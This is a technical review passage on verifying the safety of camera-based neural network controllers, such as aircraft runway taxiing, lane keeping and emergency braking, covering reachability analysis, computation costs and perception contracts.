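An interval image loses the connection between neighboring pixels. Suppose a white line one pixel wide moves from pixel A to pixel B as a shift t goes from 0 to 1, and the camera blends brightness linearly. Then A has brightness 1 − t and B has brightness t, so they always add up to 1. An interval image records only that each brightness lies between 0 and 1, which also allows both pixels to be black, as if the line had vanished, or both to be white.

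In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) keep this connection by bounding each pixel's value between two linear functions of the movement. They divide the scene into objects and give each object a mask that marks its pixels and a rule for how it moves with the state. In a two-link robot arm, for example, both links rotate, and the lower link also moves with the end of the upper one.

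DeepG, an existing method, calculates the linear bounds for each object. The program then layers the objects over the background, using the masks to decide what covers what, and passes the combined bounds through the controller with a version of CROWN. The result is a range of commands, which reachability analysis turns into a range of next states. Repeating this over-approximates the states reachable at later steps.

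The tests used three standard control exercises, with color images of up to 100 by 100 pixels and controllers that were six-layer networks:

| Exercise | Time to bound a 25-by-25 image | Time to bound a 100-by-100 image |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.36 s | 4.32 s |
| Pole on a cart | 4.83 s | 17.28 s |
| Two-link arm | 4.92 s | 26.20 s |

Estornell and colleagues obtained useful reachable sets for several steps, but the bounds then loosened. The bounds were also often looser for larger images, though each image size had its own controller, so image size may not be the cause. Several steps would not be enough on the runway, where the weakest successful stress test took 26 images to push the aircraft off it.

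A runway version would also need different movements. When the aircraft moves sideways, the ground markings slant in the image, with the nearest ones moving furthest. A homography is the general rule connecting two pinhole views of the same flat surface. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) verifies networks under such camera movements and includes a runway case study, but the case study's network is a classifier and does not estimate a position for steering.

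### Position estimates from a marking of known shape

In *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026) use geometry to bound the perception error. They describe a flat target, such as a road sign or a set of runway markings, as polygons. A generator with calculated weights draws the target in black and white as an ideal pinhole camera would see it from any position and angle. They train a network on these images to estimate the camera's position and angle, then test it on a grid of positions and angles.

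If M is the largest error on the grid, the error anywhere in the operating region is at most

M + (η + δ)(1 + L_c L_h)

Here η is the grid spacing and δ is the greatest distance between two camera positions that give the same image. L_c limits how fast the image changes as the camera moves, and L_h limits how fast the estimate changes with the image. The bound covers positions between the grid points because a small move from a tested position can change the image, and therefore the estimate, only by a limited amount. The bound holds only if the whole target is in view. If up to n pixels are wrong, the bound grows by L_h√n.

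By construction, the generator's images match the ideal projection up to rounding, but the error bound also requires a finite L_c. Because a black-and-white pixel flips suddenly, no finite L_c holds for positions arbitrarily close together on either side of a flip. A strict proof would instead need a limit on how many pixels can change between any position and its nearest grid point. Santa Cruz and colleagues use L_c = 1. They also set δ to zero because no two grid positions gave the same image, although they note that positions too close together for a pixel to resolve must give identical images.

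Even taken at face value, the runway result is weak. With a small-scale copy of the markings between 1.2 and 4 m away, the certified position error is 2.03 m. An estimator that ignored the image and always returned the middle of the operating region would be wrong by at most 1.64 m. The result for a road sign is better, with a certified error of 0.43 m compared with about 0.82 m for an estimator that ignores the image in the same way.

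Conventional methods that match known points on the sign to points in the image had a median error as low as 4 mm, compared with 57 mm for the network. But they failed on at least 14% of the test images, and some of their orientation estimates were off by more than 60 degrees.

A useful bound of this kind could serve as the perception error bound in the induction argument. Santa Cruz and colleagues certify each image separately and leave movement over time to future work.

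### What the geometric description leaves out

The runway in *NNLander-VeriF* consists of two lines, with no worn paint, concrete texture, tire marks or shadows. Santa Cruz and Shoukry list image noise among the things their method cannot handle. A model containing only the centerline would also leave out the aircraft's own shadow and the crossing runway, both of which disrupted Boeing's network.

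Designers can add some of these effects to the model. A shadow's outline can be calculated from the aircraft's shape and the sun's direction, which adds two angles to the inputs. For worn paint, the model can let each painted pixel take a range of brightness. Fine texture has no short description, so the proof would have to let every pixel differ slightly from the calculated image. Each addition enlarges the set of images the proof must cover and makes the proof harder.

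The geometry is at least easy to check against a real camera. When Santa Cruz and colleagues compared calculated and real images of the road sign, the positions of its corners differed by up to about 3 pixels in 640 by 480 pixel images. In the centerline example, 3 pixels correspond to 6 cm on the ground 20 m away.

Even if the outlines agree, a network that steers from photographs may react to everything else in the photographs. One remedy is to steer from a certified lane mask instead.

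### Adding a sticker

Suppose a sticker 1 m square lies flat and straight on the runway, with its near edge 10 m ahead. In the example camera's image, the near edge is 100 pixels wide, the far edge is 91 pixels wide, and the sticker covers about 1,700 pixels. One second later, the aircraft is 5 m closer and the sticker covers about 12,200 pixels.

The proof therefore needs the aircraft's distance along the runway as a third state variable, alongside p and θ. With this variable, the sticker has to grow and move consistently from image to image and disappear once the aircraft has passed it. A proof that lets the image vary freely at each step would also allow stickers that jump around or never disappear.

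If the sticker's printed pattern is known, the designer can add it to the scene as colored triangles or as one more object with a mask. If only its outline is known, the analysis must allow any value for every pixel the sticker might touch, as in a patch certificate. An unknown position adds two more inputs. Dividing a runway 1,000 m long and 20 m wide into 10 cm squares would give 2 million positions to check.

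The pixel allowance of Santa Cruz and colleagues offers a shortcut, because it counts wrong pixels regardless of their location. In their runway test, 1,700 wrong pixels would add only about 16 mm to the bound. The addition is small because the network's output changes little when the image changes, but its estimates are also poor. None of these studies includes a test with a sticker.

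## Computing the positions the vehicle can reach

With a surrogate for the camera, a neural network verifier can bound the steering angle over a small block of states. Bounding lateral deviation requires many such calculations in sequence, each starting from every state in which the previous one could have ended. Each calculation adds some states that the vehicle cannot reach, and later calculations include them in their starting states. Most work on this problem tries to keep that excess small without too much computation.

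### Dividing the states into cells

Katz and colleagues divide cross-track errors of up to 11 m and heading errors of up to 30 degrees into a 128-by-128 grid, and start from the range of steering angles that the verifier found for each cell. From these angles and the cell's limits, they use the equations of motion to calculate the ranges of cross-track error and heading error one second later. They need only the extreme values, because a larger starting heading error or steering angle always leads to larger final heading and cross-track errors. Every cell that overlaps both ranges counts as a successor of the starting cell.

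For example, in the cell with p between 2.92 and 3.09 m and θ between 0 and 0.47 degrees, the control law would give steering angles from −2.50 to −2.16 degrees if the estimates were perfect. If errors in the estimates can shift the command by up to 0.4 degrees either way, the verifier returns a range from −2.90 to −1.76 degrees.

The aircraft holds its steering angle for one second, during which its heading changes by about that angle. The lowest next heading is 0 − 2.90 = −2.90 degrees, and the highest is 0.47 − 1.76 = −1.29 degrees. Meanwhile, the aircraft moves 3 to 12 cm toward the centerline, which puts it between 2.80 and 3.06 m from it. These ranges overlap two columns and five rows of the grid, so the cell has ten successors.

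Once this is done for all 16,384 cells, the neural networks are no longer needed. Two searches through the list of successors then check the two safety properties.

The search for the first property, staying on the runway, runs backward. It marks every cell beyond the 10 m edges, then repeatedly marks any cell with a marked successor until no more can be marked. The remaining cells have only unmarked successors, so they form an invariant set, and an aircraft that starts in one of them is guaranteed to stay on the runway indefinitely.

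Katz and colleagues proved most of the grid safe in this way, and the inconclusive cells were near the runway's edges. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues repeated the analysis and found that the aircraft can start anywhere across the runway and stay on it if its heading error is small enough. Some of the inconclusive cells are unsafe. With one steering command a second, an aircraft that starts 8 m from the centerline and points 30 degrees outward crosses the edge by about 9 cm, even with perfect estimates.

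For the second property, steering toward the center, the search runs forward. It starts with all cells within 10 m and 10 degrees, replaces them with their successors, and repeats this until the set stops changing. The final set is also invariant. In the study by Katz and colleagues, the search reached this set, a small region around the centerline, after 16 seconds of simulated taxiing. The starting set includes aircraft at the runway's edge that point outward and briefly leave the runway, so this search shows only that they come back.

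The reported time to convergence differs between papers. Cai and colleagues give 22 seconds for their rerun of the same method from the same starting set. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues give 20 seconds for both the original result and their own version, and attribute small differences between the two to how each program computes the motion and bounds the network.

That could also explain the different times, because the test for convergence requires the set to match the previous one cell for cell. In the linearized runway model, an aircraft that starts 10 m from the centerline and parallel to it is still 33 cm away, or about two cells, after 16 seconds, but only 3 cm away after 22 seconds. Slightly looser bounds could easily make the last cell drop out of the set later.

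### Where the excess comes from

The ten successors in the worked example include cells that the aircraft cannot reach. The highest computed next heading, −1.29 degrees, combines the cell's largest heading with its weakest steering command. But the controller steers harder when the heading is larger. At a heading of 0.47 degrees, the weakest possible command is −1.97 degrees instead of −1.76, so the highest next heading the aircraft can reach is −1.50 degrees.

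We can keep this connection by substituting the control law into the equation of motion before looking for the extremes. With n for the shift caused by estimation errors, the next heading is

θ + φ = θ − 0.74p − 0.44θ + n = 0.56θ − 0.74p + n

This ranges from −2.69 to −1.50 degrees over the cell, which overlaps three rows instead of five. The aircraft can still reach two columns, so the cell has six successors.

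Rounding to whole cells adds more excess. The range from −2.69 to −1.50 degrees becomes −2.81 to −1.41 degrees, and the offsets widen in the same way. The six cells together cover about three quarters more area than the two ranges they replace, and the next step starts from all of that area.

Cai and colleagues address the lost connection by composing the generator, the perception network, the controller and the equations of motion into one function. They first added the equations of motion to the network as an extra layer and ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on the result. This failed because the verifier's initial, rough bounds on the steering angle went past 90 degrees, where the tangent in the heading equation is infinite.

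The method then uses nnenum, a verifier that computes all possible outputs of a ReLU network exactly. nnenum represents them as a collection of star sets, which record how each output depends on the inputs. To move these sets forward in time, the method linearizes the equations of motion and adds a bound on the resulting error.

Unrolling reduces the rounding by joining two one-second turns of the loop into one longer calculation and rounding only at the end. The method still has to compute the set after the first second, because the aircraft could be unsafe then, but the second step no longer starts from the rounded cells.

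For one example cell, composition cut the number of successors after one step from 18 to 13. The table gives the number of cells after two steps from that cell, and the size of the final set when the search starts from all states within 10 m and 10 degrees:

| Method | Cells after two steps | Cells at convergence | Time to convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 55 | 661 | 22 s |
| Composition | 40 | 383 | 22 s |
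| Composition, two steps unrolled | 25 | 240 | 26 s |

The original final set is 175% larger than the one computed with unrolling. The two sets cover only 4.0% and 1.5% of the grid, respectively, so the improvement does not change the verification result on the standard problem.

Cai and colleagues made the problem harder by doubling the width and height of the cells and starting the aircraft within 9 m and 10 degrees. The reachable sets from the original method and from composition alone crossed the runway's edge after 3 seconds, while two-step unrolling proved the aircraft safe. In another harder version, a less well trained network brought the aircraft back more slowly. The original method failed after 15 seconds, and both new methods succeeded. The aircraft was safe in both versions, so the failed proofs were false alarms.

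Unrolling takes a lot of computation, however, because each additional step adds two latent variables and another copy of the networks. The runway analysis took 51 machine-hours with composition alone (about 11 seconds per cell) and 3,955 with two-step unrolling (about 14 minutes per cell). Cai and colleagues did not try three steps on the runway.

### Steering that changes more often

One steering command a second is slow for a vehicle. More frequent commands usually improve control, because the controller can react sooner. They also make cell-based proofs harder. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues measured how much of the state space they could prove safe at different rates:

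| Steering commands | Share of states proved safe |
|---|---|
| 1 per second | 90% |
| 2 per second | 89% |
| 10 per second | 76% |
| 100 per second | 0% |
| Continuous steering, with their new method | 84% |

These are presumably shares of the states on the runway, since the strips beyond its edges already make up 9% of the grid.

The drop to zero comes from rounding. At 100 commands per second, an aircraft that points slightly outward moves a few millimeters at most before the next rounding. If it started at the outer side of its cell, that is enough to enter the next cell, and the method then treats every position in that cell as reachable, including the far side. On the grid, the aircraft can therefore move outward by a whole cell, 17 cm, every hundredth of a second, which is a sideways speed of 17 m/s for an aircraft that taxis at 5 m/s.

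Rounding can also undo the change in heading every time, because even a steering angle of 10 degrees turns the aircraft by only 0.1 degrees in a hundredth of a second, which is less than a quarter of a cell.

The method for continuous steering avoids this by separating the controller's timing from the timing of the analysis. The steering responds to the state at every instant, but the rounding happens only at the end of a longer time step. Standard software for continuous motion cannot handle a neural network inside the equations, so ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues replace the network with a simple formula in each cell:

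1. They simulate random runs from the cell and draw a region around the points where the runs start and end, with some extra room.
2. They fit a linear formula for the steering angle in that region and add an allowance for the largest difference between the formula and the network.
3. A reachability program, CORA, computes where the aircraft can go under any steering within the allowance.
4. If the aircraft can leave the region during the time step, they enlarge the region and start again.

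The last step is needed because the formula applies only inside the region, and nobody knows how large the region must be until the program has computed where the aircraft goes.

The 84% figure is not yet fully proven, because it assumes that the allowance in every cell is large enough. The verifiers could neither confirm nor refute this for about 80% of the cells, even with time limits of up to 12 hours. In a few of the other cells, they found a difference about 5% larger than the allowance. Raising all allowances by 10% lowered the share of safe states only to 83%, which suggests that small errors of this kind matter little. But a cell counts as safe only if its successors are also safe, so one allowance that is much too small could invalidate the result for many other cells.

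The verifiers had trouble partly because they are built to check fixed limits on a network's output, while here the limits change with the input. To check such limits, ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues had to add a connection that carries the input values directly to the network's output.

### Emergency braking as a test of scale

The networks in the runway system are small for computer vision but large for closed-loop analysis. Cai and colleagues note that the joined runway networks have more than 1,000 neurons, while most networks in a 2023 competition for closed-loop tools had a few dozen. Four tools took part in the 2026 competition, which had 12 benchmarks (Sasaki et al., 2026).

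The best evidence on larger networks comes from emergency braking. As a car approaches a stationary vehicle, one network estimates the distance from camera images, and a second sets the brakes using that estimate and the car's true speed. The images are 32 by 32 pixels, in grayscale or color, so the color images have 24 times as many numbers as the runway images. The problem involves no steering, so it provides evidence about how much computation is needed but not about lateral deviation.

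Cai and colleagues divided distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s into 10,000 cells, each 0.6 m by 0.3 m/s. They varied the number of braking commands per second and the number of steps they unrolled. The time between roundings is the number of steps divided by the command rate, and sorting the grayscale results by it shows a clear pattern:

| Time between roundings | Commands per second | Steps unrolled | Cells proved safe |
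|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.10 s | 20 | 2 | 384 |
| 0.10 s | 10 | 1 | 390 |
| 0.15 s | 20 | 3 | 2,669 |
| 0.20 s | 10 | 2 | 2,892 |
| 0.20 s | 5 | 1 | 2,859 |
| 0.30 s | 10 | 3 | 5,739 |
| 0.40 s | 5 | 2 | 5,883 |
| 0.60 s | 5 | 3 | 6,035 |

(An appendix to the paper swaps the rows for 5 and 20 commands per second. The figures here follow the main text.)

The number of cells proved safe depends almost entirely on the time between roundings. In simulation, the car that brakes 20 times a second is slightly safer than the one that brakes 5 times a second: it has unsafe runs from 3,463 cells, compared with 3,617. But one-step analysis proves none of the states safe for the car that brakes 20 times a second.

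The size of the cells explains why. According to Akinwande and colleagues, the model car slows at 2.53 m/s² even when the network commands no braking, and at 7.93 m/s² under full braking. Without a braking command, it loses only 0.13 m/s in 0.05 seconds, less than half the height of a cell. A car that starts at the top of a cell ends the step in the same row, and rounding allows it to be back at the top. On the grid, this can happen at every step, so the car can run into the obstacle without ever slowing down.

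Ruling this out in 0.05 seconds would require braking harder than 6 m/s². Over 0.15 seconds, the car loses at least 0.38 m/s, so it always drops to a lower row, and at this duration the number of safe cells jumps from a few hundred to 2,669. Smaller cells would also help, but there would be more of them to analyze.

At 20 commands per second, three-step unrolling left 3,868 cells (about 38%) undecided. Akinwande and colleagues have since decided all of them, using the same grayscale generator and networks. Their procedure first looks for failures by simulating from 5,000 random starting points in each cell, with random latent values. If any run hits the obstacle, the whole cell counts as unsafe. This happened in 3,464 cells. Most of these would be unsafe with any network, because in about 32% of the grid the car is too fast and too close to stop in time, even with full braking.

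The remaining cells go through several kinds of analysis in turn:

- **Forward analysis** starts from one cell and computes a box that contains all possible distances and speeds after each step. Unlike the grid method, it passes the box on without rounding it to whole cells. The cell is safe if the highest possible speed reaches zero before the lowest possible distance does.
- **Refinement** repeats this with tighter bounds on the networks, or divides the cell into smaller parts, usually up to 36 but 144 for three of the grayscale cells. Every part has to pass.
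- **Symbolic analysis** is a form of unrolling. It treats several steps as one calculation, so it keeps the connections between them that a box discards.
- **Backward analysis** starts from the obstacle and works out which earlier states could lead to a collision. If the box from the forward analysis contains none of them, the car is safe.

Backward analysis can save work. Suppose the forward analysis shows that the car is at least 20 m from the obstacle and moving at no more than 5 m/s. Even without a braking command, the car stops within 5 m, so nothing the network does can then cause a collision. Forward analysis alone would have to continue, with an increasingly loose box, until the car stopped.

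The following table gives the number of cells that each analysis decided. The color version uses the surrogate that Akinwande and colleagues built themselves, with the sun's height as its latent variable:

| Outcome | Grayscale | Color |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe: simulation found a collision | 3,464 | 3,498 |
| Safe by forward analysis | 2,208 | 305 |
| Safe after refinement | 551 | 156 |
| Safe by symbolic analysis | 3 | 0 |
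| Safe by backward analysis | 3,774 | 4,216 |
| Unresolved | 0 | 1,825 |

Backward analysis proved the most cells safe in both versions. In grayscale, however, its total of 3,774 includes all 2,669 cells that the earlier method proved safe. Of the 3,868 previously undecided cells, forward analysis proved 2,208 safe and backward analysis 1,105. Symbolic analysis contributed almost nothing, although unrolling had been the main improvement in the earlier study. Akinwande and colleagues have not found out why. One possible reason is that unrolling helps mostly by reducing the error from rounding to cells, and their forward analysis does not round to cells.

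Braking is also easier to verify than taxiing in that the car comes to a stop. It always slows by at least 2.53 m/s², so even from 30 m/s it stops within 11.9 seconds, and an analysis of that length covers the whole run. A taxiing aircraft keeps moving, so a proof for all time also needs an invariant set.

The braking proofs use 32-bit arithmetic, and Akinwande and colleagues do not claim to account for every rounding error in the software that computes the bounds. The result for a cell that passes by a very small margin is therefore less certain than for one that passes easily.

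### What the computation costs

The grayscale problem took 1,043 GPU-hours, or 43 days on a single Nvidia H100. Most of that time, 880 hours, went to the last 20% of all cells. The 2,669 cells that the earlier method had already proved safe took less than 10 hours. Cai and colleagues needed 374 machine-hours for their three-step analysis, but they used a mixture of processors, so the totals are only roughly comparable.

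Analysis of the color problem has taken 550 GPU-hours so far, enough for just over 80% of the cells. All but three of the unresolved cells have yet to be analyzed. Akinwande and colleagues estimate that the full analysis would take about 3,600 GPU-hours if the last cells are as slow as they were in grayscale.

That result also depends on a convolutional network that Akinwande and colleagues substituted for the original color system's distance-estimation network, which uses an attention layer. An attention layer, the main component of transformer networks, uses the image to calculate a weight for each part of the image, then multiplies those weights by other values that also depend on the image. Such products are hard to bound tightly. For example, if x can be anywhere between 0 and 1, x(1 − x) is at most 0.25, but a method that bounds the two factors separately gives an upper bound of 1.

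To measure the cost, they gave three distance networks about 10 GPU-hours each on the same color surrogate, starting with the same block of cells:

| Distance network | Parameters | Cells proved safe | Average distance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.38 m |
| Small attention network | 112,000 | 55 | 0.38 m |
| Attention network of the original size | 1,730,000 | 10 | 0.17 m |

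Among networks of similar size and accuracy, attention more than halves the number of cells. The large attention network is more than twice as accurate as the others but yields a twelfth as many proofs as the convolutional one, so an engineer who wants a proof has a reason to choose the convolutional network despite its lower accuracy.

The earlier study found a similar difference in the computation required. At 10 commands per second, Cai and colleagues proved 5,707 cells safe with attention layers in both the generator and the distance network, compared with 5,739 for the convolutional version. The analysis took 3,609 machine-hours with attention layers and 374 with the convolutional version. When Akinwande and colleagues tried to analyze the same attention-based system at 20 commands per second, it did not fit into the memory of an H100.

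Adding state variables would be a bigger obstacle than adding pixels. The runway and braking problems have only two state variables each, and Cai and colleagues warn that the amount of computation can grow exponentially as more are added. If we added the aircraft's distance along the runway and divided it into 128 parts, the 51-hour analysis would take about 270 days. Lane keeping on real roads would need at least the car's speed and the road's curvature in addition to cross-track and heading error.

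### Sampling the starting states

Verifying a sample of starting states takes less computation than covering the whole grid. In *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) draw starting states at random and verify each one for a fixed number of steps. The analysis still covers every value of the latent variables at every step, so only the choice of starting state is random.

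If V of N sampled starts turn out to be safe, then with confidence 1 − δ, the probability that a new start from the same distribution is safe is at least

V/N − √( ln(2/δ) / (2N) )

Ma and colleagues use 2,000 starts and 95% confidence, which makes the second term 0.03. If all 2,000 starts pass, at least 97% of starts are safe. The correction depends on the number of samples, not the number of state variables, so a third or fourth variable would not multiply the number of starts to check. But the guarantee is weaker, because it has a time limit and allows up to 3% of starts to be unsafe, which could all be near the edge of the lane.

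The method also trains the controller to be easier to verify. During training, a verifier bounds how far the vehicle could stray, and training penalizes wide bounds. It also samples the starting states with the widest bounds more often and gradually increases the number of steps. Ma and colleagues tested the method on aircraft taxiing, lane following in the CARLA simulator and a one-tenth-scale car in a model city. The resulting controllers had higher guaranteed probabilities than those from three other methods for training safe controllers.

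Ma and colleagues' theory also allows for imperfect surrogates. As with the pixel allowance discussed earlier, the reachable set accounts for every image within a distance ε of a generated one. To check that real images are that close, they measure the average error on test images, but the theorem requires the largest error on any image. They also give no value of ε for their experiments.

Another problem is that the limits on deviation extend beyond the range of the generator's training images. For lane following in CARLA, the car counts as safe up to 1.0 m from the lane center, but the training images come from within 0.8 m. For the aircraft, the limit is 12.5 m and the images come from within 10 m. When a run approaches the limit, the proof relies on generated images of positions outside that range.

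## Deriving the perception accuracy that safety requires

The methods so far bound the vehicle's path from the images, but the same calculation can start from the safety limit and give the perception errors the vehicle can tolerate. In the linearized runway loop, an aircraft that starts on the centerline stays within Boeing's limit of 1.5 m if the combined error e_p + 0.59e_θ stays under a threshold slightly below 1.5 m. If the heading estimate can be wrong by up to 1 degree, the offset estimate can be wrong by up to about 0.9 m.

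This requirement is the same everywhere on the runway, although an aircraft in the middle can tolerate larger errors than one near the edge. A perception contract accounts for this by giving each true state its own set of estimates, any of which keeps the vehicle safe. Engineers compute these sets from the steering law and the equations of motion, then run the real network on test images and count how often its estimates fall inside them. This method needs no camera surrogate and works even if the network is too large for a verifier.

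### Allowed estimates for a lane-keeping car

*Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2022) computes such sets for a simulated Polaris GEM e2, a small electric car, driving at 2.8 m/s in a straight lane 4 m wide. The car's perception software, LaneNet, takes color images of 512 by 256 pixels and marks the lane lines with two 18-layer networks. It then fits curves to the marks and converts them to a view from above, which gives the car's offset and heading.

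The car uses the Stanley controller, a standard steering law that turns the front wheels parallel to the lane and adds a correction toward the center. With p and θ positive to the left and hats for estimates, the steering angle is

φ = −θ̂ − arctan(0.45p̂/2.8)

up to a limit of 0.61 radians (35 degrees) either way. Each step lasts 0.1 seconds and changes the state to

p_next = p + 0.28 sin(θ + φ)

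θ_next = θ + 0.16 sin φ

The car counts as unsafe when p is more than 2 m. Because p refers to the middle of the front axle, half the axle is already over the line at that point.

For the proof, Hsieh and colleagues combine both errors into one number, V = √(p² + θ²), with p in meters and θ in radians, and require that V never grows from one step to the next. A car that starts within 1.2 m and 15 degrees has a V of at most 1.23, so it would never be more than 1.23 m from the center. They construct the allowed estimates in four steps:

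1. They divide offsets up to 1.2 m and headings up to 15 degrees into 40, 80 or 160 cells.
2. In each cell, they run LaneNet on images with known positions and fit a linear formula that predicts its average estimate from the true state. This average becomes the center of the allowed set, so the set shifts with the network's usual bias.
3. Gurobi, an optimization program, searches all states in the cell for the estimate closest to the center that would make V grow. The allowed set is a circle with a radius just below that distance.
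4. CBMC, a program that checks C code for all possible inputs, tests the controller code with an arbitrary allowed estimate at each state and confirms that V does not grow. This catches differences between the formulas and the code, which uses another arctangent function to avoid dividing by zero.

The computation took between 5 and 10 seconds per cell.

### One cell in numbers

In one cell, the car is 0.9 to 1.2 m left of center and points 12 to 15 degrees further left. If LaneNet is right on average there, the circle's center is the true state.

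At 0.9 m and 12 degrees, the controller steers 20.2 degrees to the right if its estimates are perfect. Steering 10.7 degrees to the right would keep V constant, so errors in the estimates can weaken the command by up to 9.5 degrees without making V rise. They can strengthen it by any amount, since V falls even at full right lock. At 1.2 m and 15 degrees, the margin is larger, 12.5 degrees, because the controller steers harder when the car is further out. The smallest margin in the cell sets the radius, which is 0.16.

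An estimate in this circle can be wrong by up to 0.16 radians (9.4 degrees) in heading or 16 cm in offset. The heading limit is about right, but the offset limit is far too strict. At 0.9 m and 12 degrees, an offset error on its own would have to exceed 1.04 m to make V grow. The circle treats 1 m and 1 radian (57 degrees) as equal errors, but 1 m of offset changes the steering by only about 9 degrees.

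Bias shrinks the circle. If LaneNet's headings in this cell were 4 degrees too small on average, the radius would fall to about 0.10. With a bias of more than 9.5 degrees, the average estimate would be unsafe and the allowed set would be empty.

### How often LaneNet complied

Hsieh and colleagues tested at least 300 simulated images per cell, drawn evenly from all positions in the cell, from roads with two, four and six lanes, and from day and dawn. With 300 images, we can be 90% confident that the true compliance rate is no more than 6.2 percentage points below the measured rate.

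Smaller cells raised compliance because the linear formula fits LaneNet's estimates better over a small range, and because a state with little margin restricts fewer of its neighbors. With 160 cells, compliance exceeded 90% in several of them. Compliance also rose when the test images came only from the two-lane road, because the estimates varied less. Every test mixed day and dawn images, and the study doesn't report their results separately, so the effect of lighting is unknown.

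The choice of error measure determined where compliance was low. An earlier version of the study, Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, compared three:

| Error that must not grow | States with low compliance |
|---|---|
| The steering angle the controller would command | A band where the car is off center but already pointing back at about the right angle |
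| The offset alone | A band along the lane center |
| V, which combines offset and heading | A patch where the car is centered and parallel to the lane |

In each case the error is already close to zero, so almost any misreading makes it grow, but the car is in no danger. When Hsieh and colleagues required only that V stay below 1.27, the low patch around the center disappeared.

Compliance remained low where the car was far from the centerline and pointing further away from it, as in the worked cell. The looser requirement widens the margin at 1.2 m and 15 degrees from 12.5 to about 20 degrees, so LaneNet's errors there must often be large. Chakraborty and Bansal found the same weakness on the runway. A second test, with a farm robot that steers between rows of crops, showed a similar pattern.

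### Contracts that are not circles

*Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) replaced the circles with logical formulas, which can describe sets of almost any shape. Two programs build each formula. The first proposes a decision tree that separates safe pairs of true state and estimate from unsafe ones. The second, again Gurobi, looks for a pair that breaks the safety rule even though the tree allows it. If it finds one, the first program adds the pair to its unsafe examples and proposes a new tree. The finished contract must include every safe estimate in the training data, which came from 24,144 images of the same simulated car.

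They also relaxed the rule near the center, so that V may rise as long as it stays below 1.0. One of their contracts covers a car 0.6 to 1.2 m left of center that points 6 to 9 degrees back toward it. The contract limits two differences: the true position minus its estimate, in meters, and the true heading minus its estimate, in radians. If they add up to less than 0.163, the contract requires only that the heading difference be below 0.132 radians (7.6 degrees). A second branch allows some estimates with a larger sum. The first branch sets no lower limit on either difference, so it accepts estimates that place the car too far left or pointing too far left, since these errors only make the car steer harder toward the center.

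Astorga and colleagues compared their formulas with the circles on the same 40 regions. In a "safe" region, every training estimate obeyed the relaxed rule, and in an "unsafe" one, at least one did not. One kind of formula uses only the errors, while the other uses the true state and the estimate separately:

| | Circles | Formulas on errors | Formulas on states and estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions with a contract | 40 | 38 | 33 |
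| Average time per region | 5 s | 94 s | 98 s |
| Correct on new images, safe regions | 96.4% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Correct on new images, unsafe regions | 56.8% | 96.4% | 96.6% |
| Correct in the worst unsafe region | 0% | 72.3% | 80.9% |

These percentages are the share of images on which a contract is "correct", meaning that it accepts a safe estimate or rejects an unsafe one. They are not compliance rates, because a network that was often dangerously wrong could still give a high score.

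A few of the contracts also lack a full proof. Gurobi sometimes returned false counterexamples because of rounding, and Astorga and colleagues accepted a contract if Gurobi found no other counterexamples. They acknowledge that this does not prove the contract safe.

A contract can reveal a perception error that has not yet caused harm. In one test image, the car is in the right-hand lane of a three-lane road, but LaneNet detects only two lanes and places the car in the left one. The car still obeys the safety rule at low speed but would break it at higher speed. Because the contract covers a range of speeds, the estimate violates it in both cases.

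### Removing the conditions that perception cannot handle

The contracts so far are derived from the safety requirement, without fixing in advance how often perception will comply. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, start from a chosen compliance rate and look for conditions under which the contract also ensures safety. Their main example is a simulated aircraft that lands by camera, starting 2.3 km from the touchdown point and 120 m up. A neural network finds known points on the runway in each image, and a geometric calculation uses them to estimate the aircraft's position. The aircraft must stay inside a series of boxes that get smaller toward the runway.

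The procedure is a loop:

1. Sample states and lighting conditions, and record the estimates.
2. Fit the average estimate at each state, then a radius that covers the chosen share of the estimates.
3. Compute the reachable set, allowing any estimate within that radius.
4. If the whole reachable set stays in the boxes, stop. If all of it lies outside a box at some time, report a failure.
5. If part of it leaves the boxes, split the starting positions, drop the lighting conditions with the largest errors, and repeat.

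With a target of 90% and 40,000 samples, the loop found a safe contract with 92.4% compliance after 12 rounds. It removed most of the very dim and very bright conditions. It also removed a region of nearly normal light where glare from a low sun hid the runway points, but kept some dim conditions where the low sun made up for the lack of light.

Li and colleagues then simulated 30 landings under the remaining conditions. All 30 stayed in the boxes, although one left the computed reachable set. Under the removed conditions, 8 of 10 landings failed. For a second set of starting positions, the loop returned a failure, and all 30 landings simulated from the states it identified failed.

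The second example, a drone that flies through gates, had a compliance target of only 70% because its perception was so sensitive. Actual compliance was 72.4%, yet all 20 test flights were safe. When conditions fell outside the contract, 19 of 20 flights failed.

*Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the same approach to show that the landing aircraft converges to within 3.6 m of its intended path. The images include Google Earth views of Heathrow and O'Hare. CROWN, the bounding method used for frame certificates, checks that the distance from the path shrinks under every allowed estimate, but it does not analyze the perception network.

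### What a compliance rate says about safety

A contract establishes the safety of an abstract vehicle whose estimates always lie in the allowed sets. By the induction argument, the real vehicle is also safe if every estimate along its path complies. None of these networks meets that condition, so the proofs do not carry over to the real vehicles. The compliance rate shows how often the estimate from a single image violates the assumption.

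If 90% of images comply with the contract, anywhere from none to 90% of drives may comply throughout, depending on how the violations are distributed. The per-image rate therefore doesn't establish that 90% of drives are safe. LaneNet's car takes 10 images a second, or 200 in a 20-second drive. If each image complied independently with a probability of 90%, the chance of all 200 complying would be less than one in a billion. Under the same assumption of independence, a 90% chance of an hour without a violation would require that only about 3 images in a million violate the contract. But violations tend to cluster. If they all occurred in one drive out of ten, perhaps because of glare, the other nine would comply throughout.

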